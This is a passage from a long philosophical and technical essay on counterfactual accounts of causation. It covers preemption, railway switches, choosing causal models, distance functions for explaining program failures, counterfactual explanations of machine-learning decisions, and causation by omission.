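2. Some statement C in the set is true, and if A had been false and C true, B would have been false.
3. No weaker statement in the set would do in place of A. For example, if A says that two things happened, it must not be enough to say that one of them did.

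To evaluate the counterfactual in the second condition, Halpern and Pass look at the nearest worlds where A is false and C is true. They assume a finite number of worlds, so if any such worlds exist, at least one is nearest. They also require each world to be closer to itself than any other is. Unlike Lewis, they do not require every pair of worlds to be comparable.

Their main theorem is that X = x is a cause by one definition exactly when it is a cause by the other, given a suitable set of statements to hold fixed and an ordering that corresponds closely enough to a causal model. The nearest worlds must obey the model's equations and keep the actual context unless the supposition itself changes it. There must also be a world for every combination of values.

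The theorem does not establish whether resemblance between worlds would produce such an ordering. Halpern and Pass give an example with the same rocks and equations but an unusual ranking, in which the ordering departs from the model.

| World | Bottle | Distance in their example | Distance without backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both throw (the actual world) | shatters | 0 | 0 |
| Neither throws | survives | 1 | 2 |
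| Only Suzy throws | shatters | 2 | 1 |

By the ranking in their example, if Billy had not thrown, neither would Suzy, and the bottle would have survived. Billy's throw therefore counts as a cause of the shattering even if we hold nothing fixed. All three worlds obey the equations. The problem is that the nearest world without Billy's throw has a different context, so we backtrack from his not throwing to a change in whatever led both children to throw.

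Halpern and Pass can prevent backtracking by holding the actual context fixed. Every permitted choice of what to hold fixed must include the context, because something counts as a cause if even one permitted choice succeeds. They see the freedom to decide whether to require this as an advantage, since people sometimes do backtrack when they judge causes. The drawback is that we now exclude backtracking by a decision about what to hold fixed, whereas Lewis wanted the similarity ordering to exclude it.

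Lewis's weights rule out this ranking, but they may fail to support the verdict about Suzy. Suppose that she had not thrown and that Billy's rock had still not hit the intact bottle. In one world, his rock vanishes in mid-air and the bottle survives. In another, the bottle bursts by itself just before his rock arrives. Each world needs a small miracle to stop Suzy's throw and another afterwards, and each matches ours perfectly until just before her throw. Lewis's first three weights rank them equally, so it is false that the bottle would have survived. The causal model excludes the second world, because an intervention on BH leaves the equation for BS unchanged, and by that equation a bottle that nothing hits does not break.

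One remedy is to compare worlds by the causal rules they share, as well as by the facts. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu et al., 2025) defines such an ordering. World A is at least as close to ours as world B if A shares with our world every causal rule and every fact that B does.

Their example is a video game in which key 3 makes a character jump. Nobody is pressing the key, and the character is standing still. If someone had pressed it, there are two worlds to compare. In one, the character jumps, which keeps the rules but changes two facts. In the other, the character stands still, which changes only one fact but breaks the rule about key 3. Neither world is closer to the actual one, so the character might have jumped, but we can't say that it would have. If we hold the rule fixed as well, only the first world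 is left, and the character would have jumped. Similarly, if we hold fixed the rule that bottles don't break unless something hits them, we can ignore the world where the bottle bursts by itself.

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues interpret a small miracle as a minimal change to the rules, and they prove that such counterfactuals can express the modified Halpern–Pearl definition without mentioning interventions. This brings the definition back into Lewis's framework, but it does not achieve his aim of explaining causation in non-causal terms, since the rules already contain causal information.

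### Bob and the bomb

In another example from Halpern and Pass, similarity seems to do better than equations. Bob is in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. Was his running away a cause of the explosion?

Suppose one variable represents what Bob does, with one value for running away and one for each code he could enter. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, running away was a cause of the explosion if some other value of this variable would have prevented it. Entering the right code would have prevented it, so running away counts as a cause, even though Bob had only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of guessing the code.

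With a similarity ordering, we instead ask what Bob does in the closest worlds where he stays. If he knows the code, he enters it, so running away was a cause. If he doesn't know it, he presumably enters a wrong one. Worlds where he enters different codes may be equally close, but the bomb still explodes in some of them, so we can't say that it would not have exploded if he had stayed. Either way, running away was not a cause if he didn't know the code. Halpern and Pass think this is arguably the more reasonable answer.

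They add that the comparison reverses if the code has only one digit. Bob could then easily have guessed it, so it seems right to count his running away as a cause. But the similarity version counts it as a cause only if he enters the right digit in all the nearest worlds where he stays.

We can recover the Halpern–Pearl answer by holding fixed the statement "Bob runs away or he enters the right code", which is true because he runs away. If we then suppose that he doesn't run away, he must enter the right code. The theorem about agreement relies on "or" statements of this form. But holding the statement fixed also makes running away a cause when the code has 100 digits. Neither holding it fixed nor leaving it out gives the preferred answer in both cases, because the cases differ in how likely Bob was to succeed, and the definition does not depend on that probability. Lewis's 1986 definition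 does use chances, but it may not help either. If Bob had stayed and guessed a one-digit code, the chance of an explosion would have been 90%, which is not obviously "much lower" than 100%.

We also can't hold fixed just any true "or" statement. Halpern and Pass warn that if we did, everything would count as a cause of everything else. Suppose a dog barked in the next street while the bottle was shattering. Then "the dog barked or the bottle did not shatter" is true. If we hold it fixed and suppose that the dog did not bark, it follows by logic alone that the bottle did not shatter, so the shattering depends on the barking. The same argument works for any two things that both happened, so the definition must restrict which facts can be held fixed.

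### Switches

Andreas and Günther object that holding facts fixed solves preemption but creates a new problem. They use a story of Hall's like the one about Jill's switch, but with nobody tied to the line. A woman called Flipper sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and it would have reached its destination either way. Andreas and Günther agree with Hall that flipping the switch did not cause the train to arrive.

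The obvious model has a variable for whether Flipper flips the switch, a variable for each track that records whether the train is on it, and a variable for whether the train arrives. The train is on the right-hand track if Flipper flips the switch and on the left-hand track if she does not, and it arrives if it is on either track. In fact the train was never on the left-hand track. If we hold this fixed and suppose that she did not flip the switch, the train is on neither track and does not arrive. The flip is therefore a cause of the arrival. The reasoning is the same as for Suzy, with the empty left-hand track in place of Billy's failure to hit the bottle.

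The same problem arises when a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. We can suppose that the boulder never came loose while holding fixed that it is rolling towards him. In the model that Andreas and Günther use, the hiker ducks if and only if the boulder comes loose, so he does not duck, and the boulder hits him. The boulder's coming loose therefore counts as a cause of his survival. Hitchcock said it is not a cause. A model has that result if it has no separate variable for the boulder's rolling towards the hiker, because supposing that the boulder never came loose then also removes the danger.

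Andreas and Günther conclude that theories of this kind can't handle both preemption and switches. If a theory lets us hold facts fixed, it gives the right result for preemption but the wrong one for switches, and if it doesn't, the reverse is true. Lewis's 1973 theory also gets switches wrong. It counts flipping a railway switch as a cause of the train's arrival, because a causal chain runs from the flip, through the train's being on the right-hand track, to its arrival.

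Their own theory starts by removing enough information from the model to leave open whether the effect occurs, rather than by considering what would have happened without the cause. Adding the cause must then guarantee the effect, and must still do so whichever other actual facts we also fix. For Suzy, we can keep only the information that Billy's rock did not hit. This leaves open whether the bottle shatters, and adding her throw guarantees that it does. For the train, the equations guarantee that it arrives even if we remove all the information about what happened. We therefore cannot leave the arrival open, so nothing in the model, including the flip, caused it.

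Some defenders of holding facts fixed reply that the model is too simple, since a train can take the left-hand track only if nothing is blocking it. But if we add that condition for the left-hand track alone, the equations become identical to those for the trainee assassin and his supervisor, with the flip in place of the trainee's shot and the clear left-hand track in place of the supervisor's readiness to fire. A theory that uses only equations and values must then treat the flip and the shot alike, though most people call only the shot a cause. Andreas and Günther answer that we should add the same condition for the right-hand track, which restores the difference between the two cases. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition still counts the flip as a cause in this fuller model. Andreas and Günther's own theory avoids that result only by adding the condition that leaving the switch alone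 would not also have brought about the arrival.

Halpern and Hitchcock proposed a model with variables for whether each track is blocked, but none for where the train is. The train arrives if Flipper flips the switch and the right-hand track is clear, or if she does not and the left-hand track is clear. Both tracks are actually clear. If we hold that fixed and remove the flip, the train still arrives, so the flip alone is not a cause. But the train would not have arrived if she had not flipped the switch and the left-hand track had been blocked. The flip and the clear left-hand track are therefore jointly a cause, and the flip is part of it. This is better than counting the flip as a cause outright, though calling it even part of a cause may conflict with common sense. Halpern has also dealt with switches by adding a normality ordering to the model.

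Another reply appeals to the rule, which McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, that different variables must stand for things that could occur together. A single train can't be on both tracks at once, so its being on the left and its being on the right should be two values of one variable. The flip then only determines which value the variable has, and the train arrives either way. We can no longer hold fixed that the left-hand track was empty without also holding fixed that the train was on the right, so the flip is not a cause.

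This seems to be the best reply, because it doesn't change the verdict about Suzy. Two rocks can hit a bottle at once, so each hit can still have its own variable. But McDonald points out that there could also have been two trains, one on each track. If we allow for that possibility, the two variables are legitimate and the flip is a cause again.

### Choosing a model

Equations do make some counterfactuals much easier to evaluate. McDonald's dissertation, *Actual Causation* (2022), applies them to a losing bet like Lucky's and to Nixon's button, without comparing worlds in either case. The first model has a variable for the bet, a variable for the coin, and an equation on which the bettor wins if the two match. An intervention that changes the bet doesn't change the coin, so the bettor would have won. The second model has an equation on which there is a nuclear war if Nixon presses the button,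 so an intervention that makes him press it produces the war.

Causal models still rely on similarity. Like Lewis's theory, they keep as much as possible the same between the two worlds, as Park, Yang and Icard (2026) observe in *Counterfactual spaces*. The supposed world in a causal model has the same exogenous values as ours, and its equations differ only where we intervene. Lewis had to argue for how he weighted different kinds of similarity, but in causal models maximal similarity is part of the definition. Park and colleagues propose a framework in which how much two worlds share can range from nothing to everything.

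The two approaches also allow different inferences. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* discusses Briggs's result about counterfactuals whose consequents are themselves counterfactuals. If we evaluate these with causal models in the natural way, "if A were so, C would be so" and A can both be true while C is false. That is impossible on Lewis's theory, because if A is true, the nearest world where it is true is our own. Suppositions of the form "if A and B had not both been so" cause problems for similarity theories, but Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, finds that an intervention-based theory also makes incorrect predictions about them.

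A greater problem is that the equations need an interpretation. They may represent causal influence, as McDonald assumes for the bet and the button. The coin then stays the same because whoever wrote the model already believed that bets do not affect coins, so the charge of circularity returns. McDonald reports that most philosophers instead take equations to represent counterfactuals. Causation might then still be reducible to something else, but we need an account of what makes those counterfactuals true. That account has to exclude backtracking, and philosophers still disagree about whether interventions do this any better than Lewis's miracles.

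McDonald argues that theories based on equations rely on an unexplained notion of which models are "apt", just as Lewis's theory relies on an unexplained notion of similarity. Suppose Suzy throws the only brick in sight at a window and breaks it. If she hadn't, Billy would have broken the window with the same brick. A model with one variable for her throw and one for the window wrongly implies that the window would have survived without her throw. The model obviously ought to include Billy, but it is hard to state a rule that requires this. A rule that we must include everything relevant is no clearer than a rule that we must choose the most similar world. If the rule is instead to include whatever gives the right answer, we can't use the theory to find that answer.

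In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald defends a new principle for choosing models in response to pairs of cases that have the same equations but different causes. If one variable affects another both through an intermediate variable and in some other way, the model must include the intermediate variable. Billy's throw is such a variable, because Suzy's throw prevents it and also breaks the window directly, so the two-variable model is not apt.

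But the natural way of including Billy breaks the rule that settled the train case. There is only one brick, so Suzy and Billy can't both throw it, and under that rule their throws should not have separate variables. McDonald considers giving up the rule for counterfactuals but finds that this gives wrong answers elsewhere.

Hitchcock has called the choice of a model "more a matter of art than science". McDonald thinks this may be acceptable for causal explanations, which partly depend on what people want to know. It is harder to accept for causation itself, if what caused what is supposed to be independent of us. In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald tries to preserve that independence by making causation relative to a set of background possibilities. Flipper did not cause the train to arrive relative to possibilities that include only one train, but she did relative to possibilities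 that include a second. On this view, both statements are objectively true, and whether she caused the arrival has no answer until someone specifies which possibilities are open.

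## Finding causes with a distance function

A computer can't rank worlds by judgement, so someone has to specify exactly how far apart any two worlds are before it can apply a definition like Lewis's. Computer scientists who study why software fails therefore often use a distance function, which gives a number for how far apart two worlds, states or program runs are.

Lewis asked whether the effect was missing from the nearest worlds without a suspected cause. A distance function also makes it easy to work in the opposite direction, by finding the nearest world without the effect and seeing what else is different there.

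### Starting from the effect

Suppose a lamp lights if and only if its switch is on (A) and at least one of its two batteries is charged (B or C). All three conditions hold, so the lamp is lit. Each change to a condition has a cost, and the distance to another world is the total cost of the changes. These are the worlds where the lamp is dark:

| What is different | Distance if every change costs 1 | Distance if A costs 3, and B and C cost 1 each |
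|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 |
| A and either B or C | 2 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 5 |

If every change adds 1 to the distance, the switch is off in the nearest dark world, so A is the cause. If changing A adds 3 and every other change still adds 1, both batteries are flat in the nearest dark world, so B and C are the causes instead of A.

Lewis would remove one condition at a time. Removing A turns the lamp off, but removing only B or only C doesn't, because the other keeps it lit. So A is the only cause, whatever the costs. The two methods agree when the costs are equal, but with the other costs they identify no cause in common.

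The methods differ because removing a condition shows whether the effect depended on it, whereas removing the effect shows the smallest change that would have prevented it. An engineer might have good reason to treat two flat batteries as a smaller change than a switch in the other position. It would still be odd to conclude that the switch had nothing to do with the light, since the lamp would have been dark if the switch had been flipped.

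Starting from the effect helps with overdetermination. If two rocks hit a bottle at once, removing either throw alone leaves the bottle broken, but neither throw happens in the nearest world where the bottle survives, so both count as causes. The method does not help with late preemption. If Suzy and Billy both throw and Suzy's rock arrives first, the nearest world where the bottle survives is still one where neither throws, so Billy's throw also counts as a cause.

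### Explaining a program error

A model checker takes a mathematical model of a system and a description of how the system should behave, and checks whether every possible run behaves that way. If a run does not, the checker can return that run as a counterexample. Counterexamples can be very large, and they show that something went wrong but not why.

*Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) builds on a method for explaining failed runs that Groce and colleagues published in 2006. That method starts from the effect and searches for the error-avoiding run nearest to the failed one. It describes causes by the values variables have after a certain number of steps.

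Suppose a checkout program charges $10 per item and takes off $15 for a discount code and $15 for membership. A member with a code buys three items, so the total is $0, and the program crashes because it can't process a $0 payment. If we measure distance by how many inputs differ, several runs without a crash are equally close to this one. The customer has no code in one, is not a member in another, and buys more items in others. Together these runs show how the total came to be $0, but not that the programmer forgot to allow for free orders, because every run uses the same faulty program.

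Parreaux and colleagues start from a suspected cause instead. They represent a system as a set of states with permitted moves between them. Suppose the actual run passes through some set of states C and then reaches an effect. C is a cause of the effect if and only if:

1. the system has at least one run that avoids C; and
2. among the runs that avoid C, none of those nearest to the actual run reaches the effect.

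In their example, a highway runs north past exits A, B and C into a small town, and access roads A, B and C lead from the town to another highway. A driver takes exit B, goes straight east and gets stuck in a traffic jam on access road B. If we compare the direction of travel at each step, two routes that avoid exit B differ from the actual route at only one step. One takes exit A and the other takes exit C, and both then go straight east and miss the jam. Other routes avoid exit B and still end up on access road B, but they differ at more steps. By this measure, taking exit B was a cause of getting stuck.

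The result depends on the distance function. Parreaux and colleagues consider three:

- **Prefix distance** is 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of steps for which two runs agree from the start. Esteves uses the same idea for worlds.
- **Hamming distance** is the number of steps at which the labels of two runs differ.
- **Levenshtein distance** is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of labels into the other. It suits runs that consist of actions, since leaving out one action does not make all the later ones count as different.

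In another of their examples, the actual run has the labels a, b, c, d and passes through a suspected cause before reaching the effect. Two other runs avoid the suspected cause, and both diverge from the actual run at the first move.

| Labels of the other run | Does it reach the effect? | Prefix distance, comparing states | Hamming distance, comparing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | no | 1/2 | 0 |
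| a, b, a, d | yes | 1/2 | 1 |

The two runs are equally far from the actual run under prefix distance, and one of them reaches the effect, so the suspect is not a cause. Under Hamming distance, the run that avoids the effect is nearer, which makes the suspect a cause. Hamming distance also violates one of Lewis's conditions on a similarity ordering, that no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world is to itself. Here a different run is at distance 0 from the actual one because the labels omit whatever distinguishes them.

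Parreaux and colleagues suggest when each distance might be reasonable, but leave it to future experiments to find out which gives the best results. What they prove is that a computer can check a suspected cause efficiently with any of the three, at least when the actual run is finite. The time needed is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For Hamming distance, the method is:

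1. Delete the suspected cause from the system.
2. Give each remaining state a weight of 0 if its label matches the actual run at that step, and 1 if it does not. The total weight of a path is then its distance from the actual run.
3. Find the lightest path that reaches the effect and the lightest path that ends without it.
4. The suspect is a cause if and only if the path without the effect is lighter.

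They also connect this definition to causal models. A run works through a model's equations, and each step either follows an equation or overrides it with an intervention. The Hamming distance from the actual run is then the number of interventions. If every variable has just two values, anything that passes the "but for" test is also a cause by this definition. With more values the two can differ, as they did for Bob and the bomb, because the distance definition requires every equally near alternative to prevent the effect.

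### Losing strategies

Sometimes we want to know why a strategy fails, not just why one run does. Parreaux and colleagues consider games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. A strategy assigns a move to each position, regardless of what happened earlier. A set of positions causes a strategy to lose if the strategy can lead to a loss through those positions, the player has some strategy that avoids them, and all the strategies nearest to the original that avoid them win.

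The paper also defines an explanation as a set of positions such that the player could have won by changing the decisions made at exactly those positions. The search for a minimal explanation starts from the effect, because such an explanation leads to a winning strategy as near as possible to the losing one.

| Distance between two strategies | Checking a suspected cause | Checking that an explanation is minimal |
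|---|---|---|
| Prefix: how early their possible plays diverge | polynomial time | not studied |
| Hamming: the number of positions where they choose different moves | polynomial time if the game has no loops | coNP-complete |
| The largest number of such positions along any one play | left to future work | not polynomial unless P = NP |

A coNP-complete problem also has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. So in some games it is easy to check whether particular positions caused a loss, but probably hard to confirm that a proposed change is the smallest that would have prevented it. This difficulty does not arise for a single run and the Hamming distance, because the nearest run without the effect is the lowest-weight path to another ending.

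### Runs that never end

Some systems, such as the controller of a lift, keep responding to their surroundings and have no natural last step. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, define causation for such systems. A cause is a property of the inputs, such as "someone presses the button at the first step", and an effect is a property of the outputs. A property of the inputs is a cause if it meets three conditions:

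1. The actual run has both the cause and the effect.
2. The nearest runs without the cause also lack the effect.
3. No narrower property meets the first two conditions.

Coenen and colleagues show how a model checker can test these conditions. *Checking and Sketching Causes on Temporal Sequences*, by Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, describes CATS, a tool that automates this test and can also search for causes by filling in the blanks in a partly written formula.

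Definitions of this kind usually compare only the inputs of two runs. This avoids the problem of Nixon's button, because an input's consequences, however large, do not make a run less similar to the actual one. It also removes the need to weigh miracles, since the inputs can vary without breaking the system's rules. But whoever describes the system has to decide which events are inputs and which are outputs, and that choice determines much of what can cause what.

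When runs are infinite, there may be no nearest run, just as there was no nearest world in Lewis's example of the printed line. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) gives the example of a lift that moves up and down between the bottom and middle floors forever. Suppose that from some point on it had only moved down. A run where this starts after four steps is closer to the actual run than one where it starts after two, a run where it starts after six is closer still, and so on, so no run is nearest. Lewis's rule still works, because the lift ends up staying on the bottom floor in every run of the series. According to Finkbeiner and Siber, Coenen and colleagues avoided the problem by allowing only similarity relations for which nearest runs exist, which makes the resulting causes less precise.

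### Runs that cannot be ranked

If distance is a single number, any two runs can be compared, even when they differ from the actual run in unrelated ways. Finkbeiner and Siber think this is unrealistic for infinite runs. They instead count one run as at least as close as another if every change from the actual run in the first also appears in the second. Two runs with different changes may then be impossible to rank.

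The lift's actual moves are up, down, up, down and so on. Suppose it had at some time moved up twice in a row. Its second move could have been up, in which case it would have been on the top floor after two moves, or its fourth move could have been up, in which case it would still have been on the bottom floor after two moves, as it actually was. Each of these runs differs from the actual one in one move, but not the same move, so neither is closer to it.

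Finkbeiner and Siber start from a version of Lewis's rule in which "if A were so, C would be so" is true if C holds in some A-world and in every A-world at least as close. When all worlds can be ranked, this is equivalent to the rule given earlier. In the lift example, this version makes it true that the lift would have been on the top floor after two moves, because it is there in the run where the second move changes, and no closer run is a counterexample. The run where the fourth move changes likewise makes it true that the lift would *not* have been on the top floor.

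They repair the rule by applying the test along every path towards the actual run. For every A-world, there must be an A-world at least as close such that C holds in it and in all closer A-worlds. Both statements about the lift are then false, which seems right, since the lift might or might not have been on the top floor. When all worlds can be ranked, the repaired rule agrees with Lewis's. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a computer can always decide whether such a counterfactual is true of a run that eventually repeats itself, if their temporal logic can express the similarity relation, though the time needed can grow extremely fast.

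In *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (2024), Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues went further and gave an algorithm that constructs the cause without needing a proposed one first. Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber explain the idea behind it in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025). A run's inputs belong to the cause if every run at least as close to the actual one has the effect. If we compare runs by the changes they make to the actual run, the effect must occur with all of a run's changes in place and still occur if we undo any of them.

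For example, suppose a system produces an output infinitely often once it has received two inputs less than three steps apart. It actually receives inputs at steps 1 and 2, but it would also have produced the output if it had received them at steps 1 and 3. That run differs from the actual one in two ways, since it drops the input at step 2 and adds one at step 3. If we undo only the second change, the output disappears. The run therefore does not belong to the cause, which is that the system received inputs at both steps 1 and 2.

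For the lamp, this method gives a third answer, the whole condition "A and (B or C)", because the lamp stays lit if we change only B or only C, but not if we change A or both batteries. We no longer have to choose weights, because the nearest dark worlds now include both the one where the switch is off and the one where both batteries are flat. A dark world is nearest in this ordering exactly when some choice of positive weights would have made it nearest. However, the method no longer singles out any part of the condition as the cause.

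A result of Finkbeiner and colleagues implies that a given effect and run have at most one cause of this kind. But Carelli and colleagues prove that the description of this cause can grow doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the effect's description. A complete cause of that size would not help anyone understand a failure.

*Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* uses a single similarity ordering for everyone. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) let the ordering vary between agents and ask whether an agent can know why something happened. In their example, someone applies for an IT job and gets no offer because the recruiter wanted someone for sales. If applicants can see the recruiter's preferences afterwards, this person knows that applying for sales might have led to an offer. If the preferences stay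 hidden, the person knows only that some different application might have worked. The counterfactual about sales is true in both cases, but the applicant can use it as an explanation only when the preferences are visible.

### How strong is a cause?

A distance function can also help to measure how strong a cause is. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, compare more than a dozen measures of causal strength, including one based on Lewis's nearest worlds. They write each state of a system as a string of ones and zeros and measure distance by counting how many digits, or bits, must flip to turn one string into another. If c̄ is the state nearest to c, the strength of c as a cause of e is:

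strength = [P(e | c) − P(e | c̄)] / P(e | c)

Here P(e | c) is the probability that e follows c. The strength is 1 if e would have been impossible after the nearest alternative, and 0 if e would have been just as likely as after c.

Often several states are equally near. Suppose the actual state is 000 and the effect follows it with a probability of 0.9. Three states are one flip away, and with these invented probabilities the choice between them matters a great deal:

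| Alternative state | Probability of the effect | Strength of 000 as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 010 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0 |

Comolatti and Hoel also describe a version that treats all states within a chosen distance as equally likely alternatives. Averaging the three alternatives here gives a probability of 0.5 and a strength of 0.44.

Like Lewis's 1986 definition, the formula measures how much something raises the chance of an effect, which is not always the same as causing it. Morgana's spell failed, but it raised the prince's chance of becoming a frog from 50% to 75%. If the nearest alternative is the same situation without her spell, the formula gives the spell a strength of one third.

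The distances also depend on the binary labels given to the states. Suppose a heater's settings are off (00), low (01), medium (10) and high (11). Going from low to high takes one bit flip, but going from low to medium takes two, so high counts as nearer to low than medium does. The nearest-world formula relies on the same labels as another of Comolatti and Hoel's measures, which is based on how much the next state changes when one bit is flipped. They acknowledge that arbitrary labels affect that other measure.

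### When there is only one world

A distance function doesn't help if there is nothing to compare, which can happen in abstract argumentation. This branch of AI represents a debate as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. An argument is accepted if all its attackers are rejected, rejected if at least one attacker is accepted, and otherwise undecided.

*Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) discusses a method that Alfano and colleagues proposed in 2024 for explaining why an argument is accepted. The method treats every permitted labelling of the arguments as a possible world and measures the distance between two worlds by counting the labels that differ. It again starts from the effect, here the argument's acceptance, and searches for the nearest labelling in which the argument's status is different.

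Suppose a claim faces one objection, and two replies each defeat that objection. Nothing attacks the replies, so both are accepted, the objection is rejected and the claim is accepted. The rules allow no other labelling, so the claim has the same status in every world and the method gives no explanation. The same happens in an example of preemption, where one reply defeats the objection and also blocks a second defence that would otherwise have defeated the objection.

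Liu and colleagues use interventions and hold facts fixed, following the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. In the case with two replies, rejecting both makes the claim fail, so the replies are jointly a cause. In the preemption case, they reject the reply that actually defended the claim while holding fixed that the other line of defence was blocked. The claim then fails, so that reply is a cause.

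Liu and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer interventions to nearest worlds. Their examples do show that Alfano and colleagues' method can fail to explain an accepted argument, but the failure comes from which worlds the method allows, not from ranking them by distance. The method would have other worlds to compare if it allowed labellings that break a rule, with some penalty, as Lewis allowed miracles.

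### The nearest input with a different output

A popular way to explain an opaque decision by a machine-learning system is to find a similar input that would have led to a different decision. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, give the example of Nora, who earns $40,000 a year and is refused a mortgage. The explanation might be that she would have received the loan if her income had been $60,000. They note that in practice these methods often use an input that is close enough instead of searching for the closest one.

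As with the lamp, the explanation depends on the distance assigned to each change. Suppose Nora would also have received the loan if she had been in her job for three more years. If a year counts as much as $10,000 of income, the change in income has a distance of 2 and the change in her job a distance of 3, so the explanation is her income. If a year counts as much as $5,000, the change in income has a distance of 4, so the explanation is the time in her job. Nora gets different advice in the two cases, although the bank's decision rule is the same.

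Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the choice of what counts as similar is substantive and has ethical consequences, and that people who use these methods rarely examine it. They ask how anyone could apply Lewis's weights, which concern laws of nature and regions of space and time, to social matters. They also argue that people see the world from different standpoints and may reasonably rank worlds differently.

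Kasirzadeh and Smart's objection is strongest when the supposed change concerns a social category, as in "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." Under a simple distance function, the closest case would be a person with the same income, address and history but a different race. They argue that this treats race as an attribute that can change while everything else about a person stays the same. On a social constructivist view, historical events and relations of power created racial categories and shape what it means to belong to one, so it is unclear what should stay the same when we suppose that Nora's race was different. They think the method may require treating race as a biological attribute, a view they reject.

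Kasirzadeh and Smart think that using a causal model does not remove the difficulty of judging similarity between worlds, because someone still has to decide what the model's variables stand for and which depend on which. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has suggested that people can agree about similarity because they experience the same world and share a mental model of its causal structure. Kasirzadeh and Smart consider this psychological theory largely speculative, and say it would not settle the ethical question of which worlds to choose.

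They don't reject counterfactuals, but they ask designers to say what they mean by similarity, to justify keeping the rest of a person's life fixed, and to check whether the answer changes if they use a causal model instead of nearest worlds. Designers could also check whether the answer changes when they adjust the distance function. If Nora's explanation changes when a year of work counts for slightly more or less, the bank should at least tell her about both ways she could have got the loan.

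## Omissions, normal worlds and too many causes

You pay a gardener to water your plant while you are away. He doesn't, and the plant dies. It would have lived if he had watered it, so its death depends on his failure. But it would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered it. By the same test, her failure was a cause too, and so was everyone else's, though most people blame only the gardener.

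Lewis's 1973 definition does not raise this problem, because it covers only events that occur. He later extended causal dependence to absences, so that a gardener's failure could count as a cause (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), though he did not think absences were events (Baltimore 2011). On his view, the gardener's failure is a cause because the effect would not have occurred without it, and the same is true of the Queen's failure. Peter Menzies called this the problem of profligate causation.

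Denying that omissions are ever causes would solve the problem, but it would also rule out omissions that do seem to be causes. Bernstein, in *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, compares a weapon that goes off if someone presses a lever with one that goes off if nobody does. Pressing the first lever and failing to press the second seem to explain the resulting deaths equally well. Even a shooting may involve an absence, since a bullet through the heart kills by depriving the body of oxygen.

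Worlds where the Queen waters your plant are much further from ours than worlds where the gardener does, but this difference doesn't matter under Lewis's truth rule. Under that rule, we compare the worlds where the Queen waters the plant only with each other, and the plant lives in the nearest of them.

Ordinary events can become unwanted causes in the same way. In Carolina Sartorio's example, the Queen has asked the Prince of Wales to water her plants, but he eats oaten biscuits instead, and a plant dies. If he had not eaten the biscuits, he would have watered the plants, so eating the biscuits counts as a cause of the plant's death.

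### Omissions as nearby possibilities

An obvious answer is that a failure matters only if the missing act occurs in a world close to ours. Bernstein develops this idea in *Omissions as Possibilities*. Suppose a technician has a snack instead of performing a safety check, and a plane crashes. On her account, his omission consists of the snack, a safety check in another possible world, and a counterpart relation between them, meaning roughly that the snack could have been a safety check. Context determines which counterpart is relevant. If the technician had also promised to go singing with a friend, the same snack would count as a failure to sing when the friend complains.

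Something that did not happen is an omission, in Bernstein's sense, if it meets two conditions:

1. If it had happened, the effect would not have occurred.
2. It does happen in some world close to ours.

Barack Obama did not perform the safety check either, but to do so he would have had to know about it, know how to do it and be at the airport. Abraham Lincoln would also have had to come back to life. Bernstein calls such distant non-events mere absences. The boundary is vague. An aviation hobbyist who was near the plane and knew the procedure is a closer case than Obama, but it is unclear whether that is close enough.

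Bernstein says in this 2014 paper that she is not offering an account of causation by omission. She denies that events in other worlds cause anything in ours, and calls nearby omissions "causally salient" rather than causes. Her later work goes further. *Omission Impossible* (2016) describes the causal relevance of omissions as a kind of causal relationship, but still requires a reasonably close world. *What Might Have Been* treats relevance as a matter of degree, measured by distance from actuality, and argues that merely possible causes are causes too.

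That last step excludes the Queen, or at least ranks her very low, but it lets in other unwanted causes. In Bernstein's example, Billy shoots a victim while Suzy's "smart" bullet hovers nearby and will kill the victim if Billy's fails. Suzy's bullet does the killing in a close world, so she counts as a cause of the death. Bernstein accepts this and treats many cases of preemption as overdetermination. Anyone who wants a theory to distinguish Suzy's rock from Billy's will find this hard to accept.

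### The gardener who was never going to come

Suppose your gardener took the money and moved abroad, and that he has never kept an appointment. Much would have to be different for him to water your plant. A neighbour, however, walks past the wilting plant every day with a full watering can. The world where the neighbour waters it is much closer to the actual one, yet most people would still blame the gardener.

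In one of several similar cases that Bernstein discusses, a bystander knows how to save someone who is choking but won't because he despises the victim's race. The world where he helps is further away than it would be for someone who was merely careless, but he is no less responsible. She replies that in an emergency we should consider only what the agent is able to do at that moment, and ignore his past habits. This helps with the bystander, who is standing next to the victim, but not with a gardener who is in another country.

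For less urgent cases, Bernstein looks for an earlier omission. If a drug company habitually skips safety trials, we can blame it for not having corrected the habit. Similarly, the gardener could have reformed years ago. But if he was always hopeless, the world where he reforms may be remote too. The reply also requires causation to be transitive, so that the failure to reform causes the death by causing the later absence. The example of the boulder and the hiker gave reason to doubt transitivity.

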